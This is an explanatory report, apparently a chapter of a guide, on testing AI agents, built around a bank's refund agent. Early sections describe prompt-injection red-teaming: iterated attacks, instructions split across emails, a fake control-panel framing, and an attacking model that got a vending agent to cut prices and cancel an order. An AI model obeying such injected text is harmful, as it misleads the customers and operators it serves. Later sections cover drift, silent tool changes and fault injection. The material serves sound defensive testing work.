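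An attack's success also depends on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in Mini-SWE-Agent, the simple agent program they used for their main tests, and replayed them on the same models inside two commercial coding agents. Only 22.4% worked again. Some of that drop is probably chance, since Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when rerun on the same model. Even so, the bank cannot assume that a model's published attack success rate applies to its own agent.

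### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A small chance per attempt can add up. If every attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%. An attacker who could send 230 such emails would have a 90% chance of at least one success.

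Real attempts are not independent draws with the same p, partly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If 100 tasks each have a 1% success rate per attempt, 64 attempts on each will break about 47 of them. If attacks always succeed on one task and never on the other 99, the average rate is still 1%, but 64 attempts on each will break only one. Using the average in the formula therefore overstates how many tasks an attacker will break by repetition alone.

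Learning, by contrast, can raise the success rate above the formula's prediction, because an attacker who sees why one email failed can write a better one. Chen and colleagues found large errors in both directions. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the original text succeeded on 2.05% of tasks. The formula predicts that this would rise to 73% after 64 attempts, but the real figure was 31%. Against Kimi K2, the original text succeeded on only 0.59% of tasks, and the formula predicts 32%, but the real figure was 95%. There were probably many tasks on which no revision helped against Sonnet 5, while revision helped greatly against Kimi K2.

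Attempts on different tasks are also related. The lessons that Xiong and colleagues' attacker learned on some tasks improved its attacks on others, and in 284 of Chen and colleagues' 1,024 tasks, the attacker succeeded against all seven models. In live use, the attacker also risks discovery with every failure. The bank might block a sender after the fifth strange email, and the result after 64 attempts would then matter only for an attacker with enough addresses to keep sending.

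The bank should therefore measure the success rate after different numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 64, instead of calculating the rates for more attempts from the rate for one. It should publish each rate with the number of attempts and what the attacker could see.

### What human attackers still find

Until recently, people were the better attackers. In a contest held by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants broke every scenario, while the fixed attack broke none.

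GPT-Red, an attacking model from OpenAI, has changed that for some kinds of test. OpenAI trained it against models that were simultaneously learning to resist it. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports a trial against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the public competition's scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The human figure may be low, because GPT-5.1 joined the competition only in its second wave and received fewer attempts than the other models. But GPT-Red also succeeded against a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After rehearsing in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

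In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red only had to write the text, because somebody else had chosen where it would go and what it should achieve. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. AutoPI has the same limit, since the benchmark fixes both the place and the goal. A person attacking the bank can first work out what the agent reads, and may notice the reference line on a one-cent payment. They could send a harmless email to learn the refund limit, or split an instruction between two emails that each look innocent. Even the public competition did not allow such gradual attacks, because each agent had only one turn.

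People also come up with framings that automated attackers overlook. The most widely reusable attack in the competition presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. Versions of it, all from one participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This attack is a type of scenario framing. Yet when Damianakis and Psounis tested automated attackers against Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI's three rivals had only two successes between them with scenario framing. AutoPI had 16, because it works through every class in the taxonomy. The benchmark and target differed from the competition's, so simulations may have worked less well there. But if an automated attacker seldom tries a framing, its results can't show whether the agent resists it. The bank could have people look for new places, goals and framings, then have an attacking model try hundreds of wordings of each.

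## Injecting drift

An agent that withstands every attack can still start making mistakes when its surroundings change, as the bank's agent did when the refund limit fell. Testers can look for such failures in advance by injecting drift, which means deliberately changing part of the sandbox. They then observe how the agent performs and whether the monitors raise an alarm.

### Four things that can change

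X is an input, such as a customer's email and account details, and Y is the right answer. P(X) describes how often each kind of input arrives, and P(Y given X) describes how likely each answer is to be right for a given input. Either can change while the other stays the same. An agent also depends on its tools, its data and the model itself.

| What changes | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| The inputs, P(X) | The bank introduces student accounts, and students write shorter and more informal emails |
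| The right answer for a given input, P(Y given X) | An $80 refund that the agent could issue alone in January needs a clerk's approval in April |
| The tools and data | The refund tool starts reading amounts in cents, so a call that used to refund $35 refunds 35 cents |
| The model | The company that hosts the model replaces it with a newer version under the same name |

Researchers often call a change in P(X) "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y given X) "real drift". The names are misleading because virtual drift can also cause failures. For example, an agent that handles students' emails badly will fail more customers if the share of emails from students rises.

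### Adding a change to real records

Past records contain genuine drift, but usually nobody knows exactly when it began, so they cannot show whether an alarm came late. Fully invented data has known dates but is often too simple. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, combine the two by adding an artificial change to real records at a known point. With 10,000 of the bank's past refund requests and the right decision for each, the method works like this:

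1. **Shuffle the requests.** This breaks up any drift that the records already contain.
2. **Choose a starting point at random.** It must leave enough requests before it to train the system and count false alarms, and enough after it to see whether an alarm comes. Cerqueira and colleagues choose a point between 50% and 80% of the way through. Suppose it is request 6,000.
3. **Transform what follows.** If the drift is abrupt, every request from 6,000 onwards changes. If it is gradual and lasts 2,000 requests, the chance that request t changes is (t − 6,000) / 2,000. Request 6,500 has a 25% chance, and every request after 8,000 changes.
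4. **Repeat.** Each trial has a new shuffle and a new starting point. Cerqueira and colleagues ran 50 trials for each dataset and type of drift.

They used four transformations. One drops many of the cases that have a particular right answer, and another replaces one right answer with another, such as changing "refund" to "ask a clerk". The other two alter the inputs, either by rearranging the columns or by removing every record whose value in one numeric column is above that column's median. The bank would see a change similar to this last one if it stopped accepting large claims by email.

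A drift detector is a program that monitors the stream and raises an alarm when it finds a change. To score one, testers set the longest delay they will accept. Suppose the limit is 1,000 requests and an abrupt drift occurs at request 6,000. An alarm at request 6,250 is correct, and its delay is 0.25 of the limit. An alarm at 4,000 is false because the drift hasn't happened yet, and one at 7,400 also counts as false because it comes too late. The average delay includes only the drifts that the detector caught, so a detector that catches one drift in ten can look very fast. Testers need to read the average delay together with the share of drifts caught.

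Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven datasets. SEED and STEPD, which track a system's errors, were the most consistent. Most detectors did worse on gradual drift. The experiment gave error-tracking detectors the right answer immediately after each decision, while a bank may wait weeks to learn that a claim was fraudulent. Shuffling also removes seasonal patterns, so a detector that performs well on shuffled requests might raise a false alarm every December, when customers' spending normally changes.

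### When only the right answer changes

Suppose the bank's agent sends large claims from new accounts to a fraud team and pays the rest. Fraudsters work this out and start making small claims from old accounts that they have taken over. These are invented figures for 1,000 claims in each month:

| Type of claim | Claims in either month | Fraudulent in January | Fraudulent in April |
|---|---|---|---|
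| Large, new account | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| Small, new account | 150 | 5 | 5 |
| Small, old account | 800 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 40 |

The fraud team received 30 of the 40 fraudulent claims in January but only 5 of the 40 in April. A monitor that compares the inputs misses this change because the shares are 5%, 15% and 80% in both months. A monitor that compares the agent's decisions also misses it, because the agent sends the same 50 claims to the fraud team. The bank can detect the change only when it learns which claims were fraudulent.

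In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested drift monitors on 590,540 online transactions. A simple fraud model was trained on the first 30 days, and the monitors then tracked its inputs, scores and uncertainty over five more 30-day periods without access to the fraud labels. When Solozobov added noise to three input columns, the monitors detected a change in all five periods. When Solozobov instead relabelled more and more of the fraud as legitimate, they detected no change in any period, even though only 0.2% of transactions were still labelled as fraud by the end.

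Better monitoring software could not have changed the second result, because the monitors received exactly the same numbers as they would have without drift. The perfect score on changed inputs is less impressive than it sounds, because a "detection" meant that the monitors' combined score differed from their score on an unaltered copy of the same period's data, and a live bank has no such copy. In the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, a detector that tracked only the inputs ranked first of the 14 on every dataset when the columns suddenly changed places, but about thirteenth on average when one right answer abruptly replaced another.

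The remedy is to have people check a random sample of recent decisions. In the example, the agent paid 950 claims each month without review. If investigators who could recognise fraud examined 200 of these each month, they would expect to find about two fraudulent claims in January and seven in April. Solozobov recommends keeping the time between checks shorter than the longest period an organisation can tolerate without evidence. Policy changes are easier to handle because the bank makes them itself and can update its tests the same day.

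### Measuring a change in the mix of requests

When the inputs do change, it helps to have a number for how much. A common choice is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two sets of shares. Let P be the shares in production, Q the shares in the test, and M the midpoint between them, (P + Q) / 2. The distance is

√( ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) )

where p, q and m are the shares of one type of request and Σ adds up the results for all types. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no type in common. Suppose fee refunds, lost cards and disputed payments make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the bank's real requests, but 30%, 30% and 40% of its test.

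| Request | p | q | m | p log₂(p/m) | q log₂(q/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee refund | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.249 | −0.175 |
| Lost card | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Disputed payment | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.132 | 0.271 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.117 | 0.096 |

The average of the two sums is 0.106, and its square root is about 0.33.

Whether 0.33 matters depends on the agent. If the agent handles 95% of fee refunds correctly, 90% of lost cards and 60% of disputes, it will score about 80% in the test and 90% in production. If it handles all three equally well, the difference in shares doesn't affect its score. The bank can correct for the mix by weighting each type's success rate by that type's share in production, or it can draw test cases from live traffic, as Microsoft's ProxyDrift does.

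The distance is also rarely zero, even when the mix of requests hasn't changed. Two random samples of 100 requests from the same mix are typically about 0.08 apart, and two samples of 10,000 about 0.008. The bank should therefore measure the distance between ordinary weeks before choosing an alarm threshold.

Comparing one column at a time can miss a change in how the columns combine. If the share of large claims and the share of new accounts both stay the same, but most large claims now come from new accounts, comparing each column separately shows no difference. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tried tests that compare several columns together on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. The table had no outcome column, so they constructed one and injected changes into it. With strong drift, the best test detected 80.4% of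 the changes and raised false alarms 3.2% of the time. Neither of the two leading tests could reliably detect drift that altered 0.57% of the outcomes or less. A test that checked each column separately raised an alarm in every case, with or without drift, because columns resembling ID numbers always looked different. For the same reason, a bank should leave account numbers out of such a comparison.

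### Changing the tools and keeping the sandbox consistent

Changes to the tools are harder to inject because one change usually requires several others. If the bank starts offering payment by instalments, the sandbox needs a table of instalment plans, tools that read it, and customers who have such plans. If any of these were missing, the agent would fail because the sandbox was broken.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, address this with a system called ProEvolve. It represents the sandbox as a graph, in which the points are pieces of information and the arrows are tools that lead from one piece to another. At the bank, one arrow might lead from a customer's name to her accounts and another from an account to its transactions. A language model proposes changes to the graph of three kinds:

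- **Adding a capability.** A shop that introduces "buy now, pay later" gets new financing records, rules on who is eligible, and tools for the checkout.
- **Reorganising access.** A new tool goes straight from a customer to her past purchases, which previously took several calls.
- **Retiring a capability.** A tool or data field disappears, but another route remains where the tasks need one.

ProEvolve then updates the data tables, the tools' code and the automatic checks to match the new graph, and discards versions with faulty tools. It also generates tasks from the new graph, so no task requires a tool that has been removed. Li, Xie and colleagues started with a simulated shop that had 51 tools and produced 200 versions of it and 3,000 tasks.

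Four of the five models tested did worse in the versions with retired tools than in the original shop. GPT-5 completed 45% of the steps in its tasks, down from 56%, while its average number of tool calls rose from 8.1 to 20.6 because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. The retired tools are probably not the only cause of the drop, because those versions also included the earlier additions and shortcuts, and every version had its own tasks.

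Li, Xie and colleagues also gave the agents a record of work in earlier versions, in full or as a summary. Most agents then made fewer calls but succeeded no more often, and some did worse. Claude Opus 4.5 improved with the full record but did worse with the summary, possibly because the summary made retired tools seem still available. A bank whose agent keeps notes should therefore leave the old notes in place when it tests a new version of its tools.

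Smaller changes can show what an agent relies on. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) renamed tools, sometimes randomly, or kept a familiar name but changed the description to forbid using the tool. They also redefined a calculation, so that a tool that used to multiply by 0.5 now multiplied by 0.1. When they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on worked examples, it relied too much on familiar names. When they trained it by trial and reward instead, it understood the descriptions better but often failed to recognise that a task had become impossible. The bank could rename the refund tool to check that the agent carries on as before, and change what the tool does to check that the agent adapts.

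### Changes that no error announces

*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes changes that produce no error to warn the agent, unlike the retirement of a tool. In one example, an assistant looks up a friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account, pays the friend back for dinner and saves the account in its notes. The number later passes to someone else. When asked to pay the friend again, the assistant uses the saved account and sends the money to a stranger.

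To measure this, Ren and Zhang had agents attempt each task six times in simulated apps for payments, messages and music. In half of the runs, they changed the record that determined the right answer after the third attempt, without telling the agent. The other runs had no change. These are the success rates in the last three attempts on 700 tasks:

| Agent | No change | Silent change |
|---|---|---|
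| Reuses its notes without checking | 83.4% | 18.4% |
| Keeps no notes | 72.4% | 68.9% |
| Checks its notes before using them | 80.7% | 70.6% |

On tasks that required an action, such as a payment, the agent that trusted its notes acted on the wrong target in 143 of 849 attempts after the change, while the agent without notes did so once.

The drop to 18.4% is a worst case, since Ren and Zhang changed the right answer to every task. Judging by the figures, trusting the notes would still give a higher success rate than keeping none if fewer than about 18% of them were out of date. That calculation treats an unfinished task and a payment to a stranger as equally bad, but a bank would consider the payment worse.

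The agent that checks its notes stores the facts behind each note and looks them up again before relying on it. In the dinner example, it would confirm who owns the phone number. The check needs no call to the language model and takes much less work than solving the task again. But the researchers wrote the checks by hand for known types of task.

A tool's behaviour can also change without causing an error. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. If an agent asks for a new code repository and supplies only a name, version 1.4 creates a private one, while version 1.3 accepts the same call and creates a public one. If a company goes back to version 1.3 while an agent is working, the agent could expose code that was meant to be private. Asking explicitly for a private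 repository worked in both versions. In other cases, the tool's behaviour changed but its description did not, so comparing descriptions would not have revealed the change.

A service may also ignore part of a call. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes live services that drop a filter they cannot interpret and return a longer, plausible list. If the bank renames the date filter in its transaction tool, an agent that asks for March's fees under the old name might receive fees from the whole year and refund the wrong one. In 219 altered calls to services from 27 companies, the best predictor of a clear error was how the service stated its rules. Calls that broke a rule tended to return a clear error if the rule was in a machine-readable definition, but were more likely to fail silently if it appeared only in the written documentation.

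Some silent changes give the agent more power. *SchemaCaps* (2026) tested what happens when a tool's capabilities expand after a user has approved it. The altered tool could read files outside its permitted folder and had a new field for a web address, but its name and description stayed the same. None of the six software configurations whose behaviour the researchers could determine prompted the user to approve the tool again. The simplest protection is pinning, which means accepting only the exact version of the tool that someone approved.

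To test for such changes, the bank can swap the mock refund tool partway through a conversation for one with the same description but a different default, and then check the database.

### Detecting a change in the model

A company that rents a model from a provider may not learn when the model changes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the model kept the same name throughout, so users could not tell which version they had.

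*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect changes in a model than running a full set of tests every hour. A language model writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these logarithms. The numbers vary slightly even when the model has not changed, partly because its servers process other customers' requests at the same time, so the method compares averages over many requests.

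Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer their models, every hour for more than four months. For each endpoint, they compared one set of 24 readings with the next. They counted a change only if the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring. Thirty-four of the 37 affected models whose weights anyone can download. The companies that host these models can still alter how they run, so the models may be less stable than users expect.

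No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, or a harmful change from a harmless one. It works only where the provider returns the probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them. The method costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so a bank could run it continuously and start its full tests after an alarm.

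OpenAI also used to return an identifier for the system behind each reply, but an alarm based on it would sound constantly. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these identifiers over two months in 2026 while sending the same request to six model names. Even the names with a fixed date, which are supposed to refer to one unchanging version, returned between 37 and 163 different identifiers each. Yet Chauvin and colleagues had found no suspected changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. The studies covered different periods, which could explain the discrepancy, but more likely the identifier changes with server details that barely affect the output.

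### Regression gates

When the bank knows something has changed, it can use a regression gate, which runs the same tests on the old and new versions and blocks the new one if it fails too many tests that the old one passed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and running it after every change to the model or prompts and every major change to the documents.

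The average score is a poor basis for the decision. Suppose the bank runs 1,000 tests on two versions of its agent:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 750 | 50 |
| Old version fails | 80 | 120 |

The pass rate rises from 80% to 83%, but 130 of the 1,000 tests (13%) have a different outcome, and 50 of those used to pass. *AgentDevel* (2026), a method for releasing new versions of agents, bases its release gate on changes from pass to fail and from fail to pass. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call a change from right to wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of previously correct answers that become wrong, here 50/800, or 6.25%. They studied updates to small open models, with randomness in the output switched off. On one set of programming problems,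 in every update they compared, the new model failed at least 8% of the problems that the old model had solved.

When random variation is left on, test outcomes can change without any update. If an agent succeeds on a task 75% of the time, two runs of the same version will have different outcomes 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). The bank should first run the old version against itself to see how many outcomes change by chance, and run each version several times on each task.

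Separate risks also need separate limits. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, give the example of a coding assistant that must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, follow the required format every time and produce no security violations. A single overall score could hide a security failure if formatting improved. They tried 25 prompts on seven Claude models and found that database and login code stayed fairly stable while structured output changed more. One model's code passed a test one day and failed it the next, which they took as a sign of a silent update, but with so few runs this could easily have been chance.

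A fixed set of tests can go out of date. After the bank lowers its refund limit, a test whose expected answer is an $80 refund without approval will fail an agent that follows the new policy and pass one that ignores it. The inputs can stay the same, but someone has to update the expected answers whenever the rules change.

### The changes nobody thinks to inject

Testers can only inject changes that someone has thought of. Chishti and colleagues wrote their prompts around failures they anticipated, and they acknowledge that they have no principled way to know how much of the important behaviour the prompts cover. ProEvolve can produce hundreds of versions of a shop, but only by adding, reorganising and retiring capabilities. Li, Xie and colleagues leave changes in policy, permissions and users' behaviour for later work.

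Changes can also combine in ways their designers did not intend. Ren and Zhang created background changes meant to leave the correct answers unchanged, and checked that they did. But when they applied these together with the targeted changes and worked out the answers again, the two kinds of change interacted in 40 of 678 tasks and altered the details of the correct action.

The bank can extend its list using old policy notices, release notes for its tools and customers' complaints. These record changes that have already happened somewhere, so the list will not include a fraud that nobody has tried before. If such a fraud also does not change the mix of requests, the input monitors will not detect it, and the bank will depend on the people who check a sample of the agent's decisions.

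## Injecting faults and testing components together

Even when nothing drifts, components that pass their own tests can fail when combined. Suppose the bank's agent handles a refund in five steps: it identifies the customer, finds the duplicate fee, checks the policy, issues the refund and writes a reply. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the steps fail independently, all five succeed about 77% of the time (0.95^5). For all five to succeed 95% of the time, each step would need to succeed about 99% of the time.

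Real steps depend on one another. Picking the wrong Maria Lopez in the first step spoils the whole refund, and retrying after a slow confirmation can pay the customer twice. If the bank adds a second agent to review refunds, the first may skip the identity check because a review follows, while the reviewer assumes the first has done it. Dependence can also help, because an agent that rereads the account after paying may catch its own mistake. The true success rate could therefore be above or below 77%, and the bank has to test the whole system to measure it.

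### How to inject a fault

Many failures are too rare to wait for, so testers cause them. The best-known version of this is chaos engineering, which began at Netflix with tools such as Chaos Monkey, described in *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) as randomly shutting down servers to check that the system starts new ones. The bank would do it in a sandbox. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built a tool that follows roughly these steps:

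1. Run the task without any fault and record every model call, tool call and message.
2. Choose a boundary where one part passes something to another. It can be a model call, a tool call or a message between agents. The bank could treat a read from the agent's memory the same way.
3. Alter one thing there, such as holding back the refund tool's confirmation for forty seconds. The agent's own code stays the same.
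4. Run the task again from the same starting state, and log that the fault occurred.
5. Compare the two records to see where they diverge, whether the agent noticed and what the database contains at the end.

Comparing against one clean run is not enough, because runs vary even without a fault. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single message by one second in ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together. The job took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was under 7 seconds. A few very slow runs must account for most of that average, and some of them might have been slow anyway. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, had the same problem when they delayed replies between agents by about 15 seconds. The measured change ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower.

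The faults themselves fall into a few types:

| Fault | What the agent receives | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Nothing within the time allowed | The refund tool pays but does not confirm |
| Error | A message that the call failed | "Access denied" from the account lookup |
| Malformed reply | Something in the wrong format | A word where the amount should be |
| Partial reply | A valid reply with something missing | A transaction list that stops before an earlier refund |
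| Wrong value | A complete, plausible reply that is false | A $35 fee that appears as $53 |

Wrong values take the most care to create because absurd ones are easy to spot. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) uses a language model to change one name, relation, date or quantity in a text with the smallest possible edit, so the text still reads naturally.

Testers also decide how long a fault lasts. AgentChaos, a system that Tan, Sun and colleagues presented in August 2026, can inject a fault once, on every call, on 30% of calls or on the first three calls. Retrying will get an agent past a fault that occurs once, but not past one that occurs on every call, such as an expired password.

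### What faults do to agents

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) gave agents 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and injected faults into roughly a sixth of their tool calls. Each type of fault was tested alone in 80 runs. The agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial replies and 75 with rate limits, where a service refuses calls because it has received too many. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but a difference of three or four runs could easily be chance. Rewording the customers' requests, without injecting any faults, had a larger effect, lowering the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. The models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old.

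AgentChaos produced much larger drops. It alters the replies that a language model sends to the agent's software, and it has 65 settings that combine types of fault with different timings. On a set of programming problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, MapCoder, in which each agent passes its work to the next in a fixed sequence, lost 49 percentage points on average. Three other systems, whose agents debate, converse or repeatedly revise their work, lost between 18 and 24 points.

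MapCoder came last with all four models the developers tried, but the other three systems changed places. With Claude, the debating system did worst of the three, and with GPT-5.2 it did best. The developers conclude that a system's architecture determines how robust it is, and they report the same ranking with every model, but their figures do not support this. The results are good evidence against a pipeline that never revisits earlier work, but they are little help in choosing among the alternatives.

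In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) sought a realistic mix of faults by collecting 57,240 discussions from public projects that connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. They used a language model to classify the reported failures. About 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed replies, and 10% were delays or missing replies. More than 90% of all the failures lasted until somebody fixed them.

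They then ran 25 tasks with two open models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three common agent frameworks. A grading model scored each result out of 10. Faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23. The larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one, hence the paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance".

That conclusion is too broad for the experiment. The larger model was barely better even without faults (8.37 against 8.13), so these tasks were a weak test of whether size helps. In addition, nearly all the faults that occurred were permanent. If the only source of live data is broken for the whole run, a more capable model cannot retrieve the data either, although it could recognise the problem sooner and tell the user. The agents did this poorly, and Iannillo and colleagues describe them as treating every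 failure as temporary and retrying with small changes. The experiment does show that a bank should not expect a larger model to make up for a broken tool.

### Faults in messages between agents

A bank might split the work on a refund among several agents, with a worker that gathers the facts, a verifier that checks them and a final agent that decides. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three such arrangements on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. In the sequential arrangement, the worker's findings reach the final agent only through the verifier. In the hierarchical one, a supervisor receives the findings and decides. In the flat one, the findings go through the verifier and also straight to the final agent.

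The researchers injected 15,882 faults into the messages, and 80% of the affected runs failed. The flat arrangement succeeded 53% of the time, compared with about 3% for each of the other two. Its advantage came almost entirely from cases where the fault hit the handover of the worker's findings while a second copy was already being sent by another route. If the fault occurred earlier, before the worker had the facts, both routes carried the same error and the flat arrangement did no better.

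The 3% follows partly from the experiment's design. The injected faults removed or changed the only message with the findings, and in the main experiment nothing resent it. Some tasks also counted a correct answer as a failure if it did not rest on the expected evidence. Real systems often resend lost messages. When Zhou, Zhang and colleagues added resending and a filter for duplicates, all the runs with lost or duplicated messages succeeded.

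Resending did little for messages that arrived with missing or altered facts, because the new copy would be wrong too. Fixing those runs required checking the message's contents and consulting the original source again. Of 106 failures, resending repaired 68% and checking repaired the other 32%, and no failure was repaired by both. If the bank's reviewing agent receives a false account balance, it should query the account database itself instead of asking the first agent to repeat the figure.

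On matched runs with faults, switching to another model rescued at most 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19% to 27%.

### Are silent errors worse than visible ones?

Results from AgentChaos and *AgentCheck* (2026) suggest that agents handle outright failures better than faulty data. Truncation, which cuts off a model's reply partway, did more damage than any other AgentChaos fault, including server errors and timeouts. The agents' software usually detected a crash and tried again, but passed on a truncated reply as if it were complete. *AgentCheck* tested five agent configurations, which passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests for each type of failure in running a tool, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for each type of fault in the data a tool returned.

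The gap was much smaller for messages between agents, where timeouts led to failure in 73% of runs and partial messages in 86%. This is probably because the visible faults there were not temporary. An error message helps when it prompts a successful retry or a switch to another source. If neither is possible, the task still fails, although the agent can detect the failure.

That knowledge is still valuable to a bank. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues counted a failure as silent if the work continued with no immediate sign of trouble. Among failures with complete records, 76% of those caused by partial messages were silent, compared with 26% of those caused by altered messages and none of those caused by missed deadlines. After a visible failure, a clerk takes over Maria's request and refunds her an hour late, but after a silent one the bank may have paid the wrong amount and told her that everything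 is fine.

Which faults do the most damage also depends on the task. In the flat arrangement, altered facts ruined 99.6% of the shopping runs but only 3.1% of the software repairs, while partial messages ruined 53% of the shopping runs and all of the repairs. The bank therefore can't assume that another study's ranking of faults applies to refunds.

Silent errors probably make up a larger share of failures in live systems than in the set Iannillo and colleagues collected, because people can only report the failures they notice. Agents may miss silent errors too. In the same experiment, runs averaged 7.5 faulty replies when a tool returned wrong values and 4.2 when it returned errors, so the agents kept using the tool despite its wrong values.

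The fault behind a bad result is also hard to identify. Zhang and colleagues gave language models the records of 250 faulty runs and asked which of ten faults had occurred. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was right in 24.8% of cases. A guardrail that had wrongly let a request through was almost impossible to recognise, because the record showed an ordinary approval. In a fault test, the bank knows which fault it introduced, so the record is a useful example for staff who will later investigate real failures.

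### A refund paid twice

When a refund's confirmation never arrives, retrying risks paying the customer twice, but assuming the refund succeeded leaves the customer unpaid if it failed.

The usual protection is to make the action idempotent, so that requesting it twice has the same effect as requesting it once. The software around the agent gives each refund a unique number, and the payment system refuses to carry out the same number again. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how far this goes. The actions were adding alerts, updating support tickets and changing the status of cases, but the problem is the same for payments. In one experiment, Xu lost or delayed the reply after the action had already taken effect. These are the results on Linux:

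| Safeguards | Trials with a repeated action | Trials that left the outcome uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler setups, without unique numbers | 66 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Unique numbers and a lasting log of actions | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| The same, plus a check with the target system afterwards | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The middle row explains the paper's title. Unique numbers prevented every repeat, but the software still couldn't determine whether the action had happened. At the bank, Maria would not get the money twice, but the agent has to look up the refund's number in the payment system before it writes to her, because otherwise it could not truthfully tell her whether she had received the money.

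The simpler setups avoided a repeat in 34 trials, all of which involved changing a case's status. The target system accepted the change only if the case was still in its earlier state, so the second request failed. The refund tool can have a similar rule, like the stateful mock that rejected a second refund of fee 102. If the bank's mock has this rule but its real system doesn't, the test won't reveal the double payment.

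The full set of safeguards handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest setup. It marked an action as finished only if it could save the evidence, so when Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. A bank would probably accept that for payments but not for looking up a fee policy. Xu tested a single system on 24 constructed cases, so these figures are a poor guide to how often real agents would repeat a payment. Preventing a repeat without learning the outcome is probably a much more general problem, because a unique number doesn't show whether the first request succeeded.

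### What a passed fault test proves

An agent can pass a fault test without handling the fault. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, 55 of the 450 runs that were supposed to include faults had none. In 29, the agent never called a tool, and in the other 26 the scheduled fault did not occur. One agent converted a list of units from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task without calling the tool under test. Excluding those 55 runs increases the average drop in score from 60% to 67%.

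A fault may also do damage that doesn't show in the final result. In one test of the flat arrangement, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that every run succeeded, but in 97% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. Those runs succeeded only because of the second route. If the bank later removed that route to save money, the same weakness would start to cause failures.

Failed tests need as much care. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into the shop and airline tasks of *τ-bench*. In one test, the agent asks the airline's system to change a reservation, and the system reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again.

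The fault itself nearly always occurred, in 1,189 of 1,191 runs across all their tests. What often failed to reach the agent in time was the evidence against it. In the 141 main runs of the reservation test, the agent relied on the false report 101 times, or 72%. It would be natural to conclude that agents ignore contradictory evidence. But the figures look very different once He and colleagues separate the runs by what the agent had seen before it first used the report:

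| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the report | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

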